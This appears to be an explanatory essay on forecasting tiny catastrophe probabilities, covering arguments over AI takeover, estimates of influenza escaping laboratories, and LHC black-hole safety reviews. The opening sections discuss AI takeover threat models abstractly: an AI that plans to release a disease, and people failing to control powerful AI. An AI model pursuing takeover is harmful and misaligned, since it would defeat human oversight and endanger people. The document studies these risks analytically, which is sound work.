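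Routes can also fail together. An AI that plans to release a disease needs a laboratory and materials, and nearly any plan needs computers and electricity, which people control at the start. If a lack of secure power would defeat most of the plans on a list, the length of the list is weak evidence that any of them would succeed. TFD's complaint about people who just say that something "is disjunctive" also applies here, since they can say so without explaining what the routes have in common.

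### Safety as a long product

Anyone who says that many things must go right for humanity to survive is also multiplying steps. Soares gave a deliberately simple example in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. A cautious forecaster might give these 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which leaves a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares used these figures, which weren't his own estimates, to show that a forecaster can get a low probability of survival as easily as a low probability of catastrophe, depending on which outcome she treats as requiring a chain of steps. Carlsmith's restatements about avoiding catastrophe didn't address this, because in them humanity survived if any one premise failed.

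Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. People might manage with 15 years of preparation, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity had even a 20 per cent chance of survival when at least one condition failed, its overall chance would rise from 22.5 to 38 per cent.

Soares recommended writing out both chains and trying to reconcile them, which is good advice because the probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100 per cent. A forecaster who accepted both Carlsmith's 5 per cent and the 22.5 per cent in Soares's example would have 72.5 per cent left over, so at least one of her chains must omit routes or contain figures that are too low. This check resembles adding up the chances of all 17 Republican candidates. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports the views of people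 who thought that Carlsmith's model was biased towards optimism, but who didn't think that switching to a chain of conditions for survival would fix it.

The same criticism applies to longer arguments for pessimism. One such argument is that AI systems will eventually become too powerful for people to correct, and that a couple of dozen things will change between the time when mistakes can be fixed and the time when they are fatal. Engineers would have to get every change right on the first attempt. In a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, a pessimist makes this argument to a more hopeful character, who asks whether it is another case of the multiple-stage fallacy.

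The arithmetic supports her. If each of 24 changes has a 95 per cent chance of going well and they are independent, all of them go well only 29 per cent of the time. If the right answer for the whole set was 90 per cent, a forecaster would have to give each change about 99.6 per cent to reach it, and few people would be willing to give 24 estimates that high. The hopeful character compares this to predicting, before AI image generators existed, that nobody could build one because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. Those problems turned out to have a common solution.

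The chance that all 24 changes go well depends heavily on whether they have a common solution. Suppose there is an even chance that engineers have a method that carries over well to more powerful systems. If they have one, each change goes well 99.9 per cent of the time, and if they don't, each goes well 90 per cent of the time. Each change still has about a 95 per cent chance of going well overall, but the chance that all 24 do is 53 per cent, compared with the 29 per cent from multiplying the 24 separate chances together.

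The engineers' track record should help show which kind of method they have. A team that has foreseen each problem so far is more likely to foresee the next. A team that noticed three problems only after they had caused trouble, and then fixed them, has shown that it is good at repairs, but that skill would not help much with a mistake that nobody gets a chance to repair. The pessimist may be right about the danger, but he needs evidence of this kind as well as the number 24.

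Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who is sceptical of very high estimates, thinks takeover may really be conjunctive. He has complained of social pressure to accept that Soares had shown Carlsmith's method to be biased, a claim to which he would rather assign some probability. A defender of Soares agreed that nobody should assume a problem is conjunctive or disjunctive without looking at the problem itself.

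Carlsmith pointed out that some predictions are unlikely however they are worded, such as that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. Carlsmith thinks takeover has at least two unavoidable steps, because someone has to build powerful AI and people then have to fail to control it. Soares accepts that some arguments are conjunctive and did not reject this two-part structure, but he thinks both parts are very likely.

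## Influenza escaping from a laboratory: once in 33 billion years

Biologists estimating the risk of a laboratory escape have some accidents to count, whereas forecasters of an AI takeover had to guess every probability. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses deadlier or more infectious, and began reviewing the risks. Over the next few months, scientists published two estimates of the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both started from the same accident reports, but they differed by a factor of about 40 million.

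### From four infections to a pandemic

The reports came from American laboratories registered to handle especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) gives a total of 639 reported releases between 2004 and 2010. In 11 cases a worker became infected, but nobody died or infected anyone else. Four of the infections happened at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment.

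Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, divided those four infections by 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year is one laboratory-year). This gave a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection per laboratory-year. Epidemic models suggested a 5 to 60 per cent chance that a worker infected with a transmissible influenza virus would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

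They offered this figure as an illustration and gave reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra safeguards, which would make the figure too high. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, while the four infections are only those at level 3, which would make the figure too low.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated deaths, assuming that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of seven billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected. The paper gives a result of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths from a pandemic, or an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

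The low-end figures are inconsistent. One per cent of 24 per cent of seven billion is about 17 million, not 2 million. A 0.01 per cent chance of 17 million deaths gives 1,700 expected deaths, close to the printed 2,000, whereas the same chance of 2 million deaths gives only 200. So the "2 million" is probably a slip for 20 million, and the 2,000 is roughly right. The high end should be about 1.6 billion. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015), repeated both low-end figures without noticing the inconsistency.

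### Fouchier's precautions

Ron Fouchier, a virologist who studied influenza transmission at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, disliked these figures. According to Rozell, he told a symposium in December 2014, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Fouchier published his own figures in January 2015.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier argued that general accident rates do not describe his laboratory. None of the infections reported between 2004 and 2010 involved a virus. Workers in an ordinary level 3 laboratory use open-fronted cabinets, but his staff reached the virus only through gloves fitted to airtight boxes, kept at low pressure so that any leak would draw air inwards. They were experienced, worked in pairs when handling animals, and had been vaccinated, with antibody levels far above those usually considered protective.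 Anyone who might have been exposed would get antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. American and Dutch inspectors checked the facility.

These are good reasons to expect a risk below the average for level 3 laboratories, but it is harder to work out how far below. Fouchier gave each precaution a factor and multiplied the factors together. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly all of these factors.

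| Change in Fouchier's calculation | Divides the risk by | His basis | Reply by Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses | 4 | None reported, so "less than 1" instead of 4 | Wrong statistics for a count of zero |
| Counts ten people instead of an average laboratory | 3.4 | Ten people have access | People with access spend very different amounts of time inside |
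| Airtight boxes, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption | Arbitrary |
| Vaccine prevents infection | 2.9 | About 65% effective | Accident rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
| Drug prevents infection | 5 | About 80% effective | Accident rate already reflects prompt treatment too |
| Infected worker sheds less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing studies of vaccines and drugs | 5 to 8 is more likely |
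| Quarantine | 100 | At most one contact instead of about 100 | No data; fails if nobody notices the infection |
| Virus spreads less well in people | 2 | Adapted to ferrets | Contradicts earlier claims about the research |
| **All eight multiplied** | **About 40 million** | | |

The two factors of 100 together contribute a factor of 10,000 to the 40 million. Without them, Fouchier's answer would have been once in 3.3 million years instead of once in 33 billion. Removing the assumed factor of 10 as well would make it once in 330,000 years.

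Fouchier calculated a probability of at most 3 in a trillion per person per year. He multiplied this by the ten people with access to get 3 in 100 billion per year for the laboratory, or once in 33 billion years. But the registered laboratories had an average of 34 people with access, so using ten lowers the estimate by a factor of 3.4, even before accounting for any precautions.

That is reasonable if the risk depends on how many people have access, but those people may rarely go in. Lipsitch and Inglesby had also used records from a US government institute that counted hours of work. There were three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1 per cent per full-time worker per year. Dividing the four infections in the national data by 70,000 person-years of access gives 0.006 per cent per person per year. The first rate is about 165 times the second, a bigger difference than any single factor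 in the table. The two sets of records cover different years and kinds of laboratory, but at least some of the difference probably comes from counting people who spent little time inside.

### What a record of no infections shows

The absence of reported virus infections doesn't justify a rate of less than 1 in 2,044. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that the 3/n rule applies here, as it did to the Shuttle's early flights. It gives an upper limit of 0.15 per cent per laboratory-year, only slightly below their 0.2 per cent. This limit is too low, because many of the 2,044 laboratory-years did not involve viruses at level 3. If a quarter of them did, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent.

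Fouchier also noted that nobody had recorded an infection in a decade of influenza transmission studies. He later said that just over a handful of laboratories had studied airborne transmission of avian influenza. If seven laboratories had each worked for ten years, the chance of no infections would have been 87 per cent even with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year at each, so the record does little to show which of the two estimates is right.

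People also disagree about whether influenza has ever escaped from a laboratory. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, say that the H1N1 strain that appeared in 1977 is thought to have come from a laboratory accident. Fouchier answered that nobody knows what happened, and that scientists were testing influenza strains on people at the time. According to a post on the virology blog virology.ws, a clinical trial is as likely a source as an accident. If the strain came from a trial, it would be weak evidence about containment at Erasmus MC.

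### One lapse can defeat several precautions

Fouchier's later factors need to be right for cases where the earlier precautions have already failed. If a worker becomes infected, one likely explanation is that nobody noticed the exposure, so the worker never took the drugs. In that case nobody would order a quarantine either. These precautions are therefore least likely to work for the infections that matter most.

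In Fouchier's estimate, the drug, the reduced shedding and the quarantine together divide the risk by 50,000. Suppose that one exposure in ten goes unnoticed and that none of these three reductions then applies. Together they can lower the risk by a factor of only about ten, however well they work in the other nine cases, and 33 billion years becomes about 7 million. This rough calculation is slightly unfair to Fouchier, since a vaccinated worker may shed less virus even if nobody notices the infection.

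One in ten is only an example, but it is plausible. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) report in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that, in a simulation by Merler and colleagues, an escape had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going undetected. Lipsitch and Inglesby also quote a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections.

A false belief about a sample can defeat even more precautions. In three incidents in 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, removed material from level 3 containment without realising it was dangerous. They thought that anthrax and Ebola samples were no longer infectious, and did not know that an influenza sample contained a dangerous bird flu virus. People who receive such a sample may have no airtight boxes or vaccinations and no reason to watch for symptoms. This is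 a common-cause failure, as when the cold morning disabled both of the Shuttle's seals.

A mix-up of this kind is also a route to a pandemic that Fouchier's calculation leaves out. Suppose one infected someone once in a million laboratory-years, and the infection had a 10 per cent chance of spreading worldwide. The probability of a pandemic by this route alone would be one in ten million per laboratory-year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's total.

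Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, said it was unclear how the CDC incidents would affect his figures, since nobody had become infected. The incidents don't measure how often workers become infected, but they show that material can leave a good laboratory by mistake. He agreed with critics that his factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not available for some of the viruses, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He kept both factors of 100.

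Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued more generally, following Toby Ord and colleagues, that when a model gives an extremely low probability, the chance that the model is wrong may be larger than the probability itself. Their specific objections are more useful here because they identify factors that someone could check.

They also noticed a problem with the defence that the viruses made in this research might not spread well in people. Supporters valued the experiments partly because they might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. If only one experimental strain in four were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by a factor of four, but officials relying on the results would be misled three times out of four.

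The same problem of dependence arose when the US Department of Homeland Security assessed a planned laboratory in Kansas. The department first put the chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection at about 70 per cent over the laboratory's 50-year life. It later lowered the figure to 0.11 per cent, which reduces the annual risk about a thousandfold. Klotz and Sylvester report that a National Research Council committee rejected the new calculations, partly because they used optimistic rates of human error and mishandled the dependencies between failures.

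But Klotz and Sylvester overestimated the risk. For their worst case, they applied the annual risk implied by the 70 per cent figure for Kansas to ten influenza laboratories over ten years, which gave a 91 per cent chance of an escape and a 27 per cent chance of a pandemic. The Kansas figure was for foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, so it is weak evidence about how often influenza would escape through an infected worker.

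### Adding up laboratories and years

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) emphasises that even a low annual risk for one laboratory can add up over a whole field. It counts 14 laboratories that were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each had the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the chance of a pandemic over ten years would be between about 1.4 and 15 per cent. At Fouchier's upper figure, it would be about one in 240 million.

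Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, argued that the research was too dangerous even if every laboratory was as safe as Fouchier claimed. He used Fouchier's rate of one infection in a million laboratory-years and assumed 30 laboratories working for ten years, a 10 per cent chance that an infection would start a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did. This gave an expected 14 deaths per laboratory per year.

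Fouchier objected that far fewer than 30 laboratories did this work. His much more important objection was that Klotz had accepted his infection rate but not his estimate that an infection had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of spreading. Using that estimate reduces the 14 deaths to 0.0014. Klotz's conclusion therefore depends on rejecting the weakest part of Fouchier's calculation, which contains the two factors of 100.

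### Can anyone estimate the absolute risk?

As part of the government's review, the firm Gryphon Scientific produced a much more detailed assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports the firm's estimate as a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance per year that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. The paper assumes that a quarter of the research is American, which would put the worldwide risk from accidents at 0.008 to 0.4 per cent a year.

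Dividing that among 14 laboratories gives roughly 0.0006 to 0.03 per cent per laboratory-year. The conversion is crude because the 14 laboratories work only on bird flu, while Gryphon also considered other pathogens. But the range overlaps with Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and even its low end is about 190,000 times Fouchier's highest figure.

Rozell doubted that anyone could definitively compare the risks and benefits in numbers. The two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence, including whether the CDC's mistakes were relevant to a laboratory in Rotterdam, and nobody could predict the benefits of basic research. He thought a formal assessment would be more useful for finding safer ways to do the experiments. His doubts are strongest about the benefits. Better records could narrow the range of estimates for accidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish incidents by biosafety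 level so that researchers could divide them by the right number of laboratory-years.

In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health, Selgelid (2016) also discussed the limits of assessing risks and benefits. He recommended judging each project on several scales, including the strength of the evidence and how manageable the risks were, instead of drawing a single line between acceptable and unacceptable research. The government ended its funding pause in 2017 and began reviewing projects individually. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready.

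## The Large Hadron Collider: how far to trust a one-in-a-billion estimate

When Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that Fouchier's model might be wrong, they borrowed an argument from a paper about particle colliders. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked what a reader should believe after a safety report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where the physics laboratory CERN collides protons at very high energies.

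The one-in-a-billion figure was invented. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had not published any probability that the LHC would make a black hole and destroy the Earth. However, Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who had studied the danger, put the probability at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

### Cosmic rays and surviving stars

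People had already worried about an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Its safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possible disasters. The collisions might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They might make a strangelet, a lump of hypothetical "strange" matter that converted any ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter. Or they might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread outwards at the speed of light. The reviewers saw no reason to delay the machine.

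The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly hit planets and stars, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a report for CERN, estimated how many comparable collisions had already happened naturally. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth. The LHC was going to make about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors, so the Earth had already undergone the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times. Cosmic rays hitting all the stars in the visible universe have produced the equivalent of about 10³¹ such programmes.

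The 3/n rule would limit the risk to about 3 in 10³¹ if cosmic-ray collisions were exact copies of the LHC's, but they aren't. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at great speed. The LHC's beams meet head-on and can create slow particles. An electrically neutral black hole from a cosmic ray might therefore pass straight through the Earth without harming it, while one from the LHC might stay inside it.

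Mangano and fellow physicist Steven Giddings addressed this gap in 2008 by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. They calculated that a black hole in the Earth would either grow so slowly that the planet would last for billions of years, or grow so fast that black holes made by cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed the white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers still see.

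CERN's previous report, in 2003, had relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) calls the change of argument a retreat. The change was also an improvement, because stars can be observed and nobody had directly observed that kind of evaporation. But the article rightly complains that the later CERN report turned Giddings and Mangano's conclusion that there was no significant risk into "no conceivable danger".

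### The limits calculated for Brookhaven

Physicists did publish limits on the risk from RHIC. Dar and colleagues reasoned that if collisions in space produced dangerous strangelets, these would collect in stars and make them explode. They concluded from the number of exploding stars astronomers see that ten years of running RHIC had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth. The Brookhaven reviewers used the survival of the Moon instead, and got limits between 2 in 10 billion and 1 in 5,000, depending on their assumptions.

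Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that these are upper limits and that the true risk could be zero. He was more troubled by what the physicists had said about the limits. The Brookhaven reviewers had called limits of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000 "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but over that time a risk equal to their limit would add up to a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

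After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew their reassuring comments, tightened their limits about tenfold, and said they considered the theoretical arguments sufficient without the limits. As far as Kent knew, the US government had authorised the experiment on the basis of the first version, and nobody asked it to reconsider. With six billion people alive, even Dar and colleagues' limit allowed for 120 expected deaths. Kent calculated that matching the official standards for radiation hazards would require a risk of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

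### Adding the chance of a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues start from the fact that a safety report can only give the probability of a catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report provides P(X|A), and the reader has to supply the rest. In their example, the report's figure is 10⁻⁹. The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw. She also thinks a catastrophe would be very unlikely even then, and gives that 1 in 1,000 as well:

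P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.000001001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so improving the report's calculation would hardly change it. If the report had given Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰, the result would still have been one in a million.

This correction is meant for risks that combine a tiny probability with enormous harm. It would barely change an estimate of 10 per cent, and an extra one-in-a-million chance of losing one house to fire isn't worth investigating.

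Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, makes the point with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Programmers write bugs far more often than once in a billion programs, so a sensible reader would be much less confident of a win than that figure implies. He also quotes a creationist who calculated the odds against the parts of a living cell assembling by chance as 10 to the power of 4,478,296. The arithmetic may well have been right, but the number has almost no bearing on whether life evolved, because biologists don't think that cells arose by all their parts coming together at once.

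### How often scientists make mistakes

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity supplies extra heat. A model built from a sound theory may leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Or someone may get a calculation wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

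An argument is sound only if it avoids all three, so P(A) is itself a product:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often arguments fail. Cokol and colleagues had found that biomedical journals retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a minimum, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies suggesting that hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors.

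These figures are from before 2008 and mostly from medicine, and Ord and colleagues accept that physicists may make fewer mistakes. A bigger problem is that most mistakes don't affect a paper's conclusion. For example, Kent gives the reviewers' weakest revised limit as 10⁻⁵ in one place and 2 × 10⁻⁵ in another, and Ord and colleagues print P(X|A) where they must mean P(X|not A). Neither slip changes the conclusion. If "not A" includes every misprint, it is quite likely, but it has almost no bearing on whether the Earth is in danger.

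Long arguments offer more chances for a serious mistake. The paper by Dar and colleagues uses about 30 steps to argue for a limit of 2 in a billion per year for RHIC. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, which is more than a million times that limit.

Alexander reports what looks like a real example from an online discussion of the LHC, in which one commenter put the chance of disaster at 1 in 3 × 10²². The CERN report's count of cosmic rays for the Earth is also 3 × 10²², so the commenter seems to have calculated a risk per collision. The LHC was going to make about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions, which would raise the risk for the whole programme to about 7 in a million. Counting other stars as well would lower that figure, but it would not make the commenter's calculation correct.

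### What they concluded about the LHC

Ord and colleagues asked how small the probability of disaster would have to be for the LHC's risk to be acceptable. They did not estimate that probability or claim that the LHC would probably destroy the Earth. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments as good as CERN's had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume the chance was that low without a substantial argument.

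They concluded that the latest safety report should not be the final word, and wanted people from outside physics to help estimate the missing probabilities. They expected CERN to go ahead anyway, and it did. The LHC has been colliding protons at record energies since 2010. Its safe running so far can't settle the argument, because a safe run was nearly certain whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion, and because nobody would have survived to record a catastrophe.

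### Does uncertainty cut both ways?

A mistake in a safety report might mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure. Ord and colleagues agree, but reply that correcting such a mistake can lower a one-in-a-billion estimate by at most one in a billion, while correcting a mistake in the other direction could raise it by far more. For the same reason, doubt about an estimate very close to 100 per cent would lower it.

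This reply works only if the probability we would assign without the argument is higher than the one the argument gives. Alexander gives the example of Bob, one of a billion players in a lottery. The organisers might have rigged it, but someone who knows nothing about how they rigged it has no reason to think they favoured Bob, so his chance of winning is one in a billion whether or not we allow for rigging.

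Not running the LHC might also carry a risk. America's Future's *Why the world won't end, part 8* suggests that people might one day need knowledge only the LHC could have given them to prevent some other calamity. That is possible, but it needs a probability too, and the post doesn't give one.

### Does the doubt ever end?

Every new safety argument might contain a flaw of its own, so some doubt always remains. Ord and colleagues reply that the doubt only has to become small enough for the stakes. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses can make it much smaller.

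They also considered whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that nobody has a plausible mechanism for this, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel out. Physicists had at least described how a collider might destroy the world, even if they didn't believe it would.

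Their own paper could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that readers should take safety reports at face value. The estimate would then be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the report's figure, so even strong doubts about their method would not bring the estimate back down to one in a billion.

### How dangerous is a flawed safety argument?

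The number with the least evidence behind it is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. The retraction rates and dosing errors are all evidence about P(not A). For P(X|not A) the authors used 1 in 1,000 as an illustration, and they say that we have very little idea what the right value is. The answer depends on it almost entirely:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance | Expected deaths (of 6.5 billion people) |
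|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

Each row uses the same report and the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. In the last row, the flaw makes no difference.

A flawed proof that something is safe isn't evidence that it is dangerous, just as a student's mistake in proving that a bridge will stand doesn't weaken the bridge. One commenter under *Advancing Certainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that if a calculation turns out to be wrong, we should go back to roughly what we believed before seeing it. Alexander says much the same about his election model, where that means going back to 50 per cent. He also points out that an argument we trust only 99 per cent can lower our estimate by a factor of a hundred at most. If someone initially put the chance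 of an LHC catastrophe at one in a million, the cosmic-ray argument could lower her estimate to one in 100 million, but not to 10⁻²⁰.

It is hard to say what she should have believed before seeing the argument, but her estimate need not have been anywhere near 1 in 1,000. Ellis and colleagues explain that, under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC can't make black holes at all. Physicists took the possibility seriously because of speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, and even in those theories the black holes are expected to evaporate. If those theories are badly wrong, we lose one reason for reassurance, but also the main reason to expect black holes. A disaster would require some other theory to be true, in which the LHC makes black holes that last and grow fast enough to matter, but such black holes wouldn't have destroyed the stars already.

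In the post itself, a forum member called komponisto goes further and argues that people shouldn't assume their model might be wrong without a specific reason. Scientists learn from mistakes like Kelvin's, so his failure is weaker evidence against physicists today. This argument seems too strong as a defence of 10⁻⁴⁰, because the error rates are a reason for doubt even when nobody can point to a specific error. It works better as a criticism of anyone who picks a value for P(X|not A) without explaining how the disaster would happen.

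Another forum discussion, *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, shows the problem with giving every feared catastrophe the same probability. One commenter suggested 1 in 1,000 as a rough chance that the LHC would destroy the Earth, because the scientific majority is sometimes wrong. Another replied that if more than a thousand mutually exclusive theories of doom were each given that chance, the probabilities would add up to more than 100 per cent. A commenter called anders defended 1 in 1,000 as a starting point when there is no other evidence, but agreed that cosmic rays and knowledge of physics justify a lower figure.

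Physicists have found at least two flaws in collider safety arguments. One was the problem of slow black holes. The other, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, was that the arguments treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it is. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to ask how likely they are would be living on a planet that had escaped. By then, RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of an argument with this flaw.

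The conclusion held in both cases. Giddings and Mangano used dense stars to address the problem of slow black holes, and Tegmark and Bostrom used a model of when planets formed to put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year. The two flaws therefore support Ord and colleagues' claim about how often experts miss something, but they don't suggest that the danger was real. Two cases are far too few to show that the chance of catastrophe, given a flawed safety argument, is below 1 in 1,000, let alone one in a billion.

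### Safety arguments that don't fail together

Suppose CERN has two safety arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, both fail one time in a million. If we keep the paper's 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe when the arguments fail, the possibility that both fail adds only one in a billion to the risk. With a single argument, the added risk was one in a million.

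The two arguments may share a weakness, though. If one failure in ten disables both, as in the earlier example of the two valves, the doubt adds about one in ten million to the risk. The second argument then reduces the risk by a factor of ten instead of a thousand.

Giddings and Mangano's case has three layers. First, tiny black holes should evaporate. Second, if they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and then the ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, both of which have survived. Third, if they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars limits how fast they could grow.

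The first two layers are not independent, but their connection helps the safety case. According to Ellis and colleagues, the process that would remove a black hole's charge depends on principles very similar to those behind evaporation. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, the black holes will probably stay charged, so the second layer becomes stronger when the first fails. The third layer relies mostly on astronomy, so a mistake about evaporation wouldn't undermine it.

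All three layers still come from the same two physicists, so one mistake could affect more than one layer. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up a "red team" to try to show that the experiment is dangerous and a "blue team" to try to assess it objectively. Repeating the calculations is a good way to catch confused units or a missing factor of ten. It would have helped Kelvin less, because anyone who checked his calculations before the discovery of radioactivity would have left out the same source of heat.

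## One in a million or 10^-66: the 2015 dispute over AI risk

In the LHC dispute, only the people who called the machine safe had to defend a tiny probability. In a 2015 argument about AI, each side accused the other of relying on one. Both sides were applying an accuracy requirement with two forms. Anyone who states a tiny probability should be wrong only as often as that probability implies, and if a conclusion depends on how tiny the probability is, someone has to know its order of magnitude.

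The argument began at Effective Altruism Global, a conference held at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reprints the opening of an article about it by Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox. Matthews had thought of effective altruists as people who paid for malaria nets and campaigned for cage-free eggs, but most of those he met wanted to talk about AI. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reposts his account of how they answered his doubts. A common reply was that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk beats fighting poverty, because so many future lives are at stake.

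The number of future lives came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that the future could contain 10⁵² (a 1 followed by 52 zeros) lives of 100 years each if people travel between the stars and learn to run human minds on computers. He wrote that even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That comes to 10²⁰ lives, but his inputs give 10³⁰, since 1 per cent of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰ and a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻²⁰.

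Matthews objected that this reasoning could justify almost anything, including paying $10 to a wizard who claims he can stop human extinction with a spell. Supporters of AI safety work replied that they didn't rely on such reasoning, though one person who attended the conference confirmed that people there used it. Matthews's other objection was about precision.

### Counting Matthews's zeros

Matthews imagined someone giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The gift might lower the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.00000000000000001, or by a far smaller number, which he also wrote out in full. He multiplied each number by 10⁵² and got 10³⁵ expected lives and a ten-trillionth of a life, respectively. These results imply reductions of 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁵, which differ by a factor of 10⁴⁸. He had no faith that anyone understood the risk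 well enough to say which was closer to the truth.

Other people had trouble with the zeros too. The blogger Scott Alexander counted the smaller number as 10⁻⁶⁶ in his first reply and 10⁻⁶⁷ in his second. Carey (2015) gave the pair as "10e-15" and "10e-50" in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. None of these slips affects anyone's conclusion, but they suggest that people were using such numbers to mean "very, very small".

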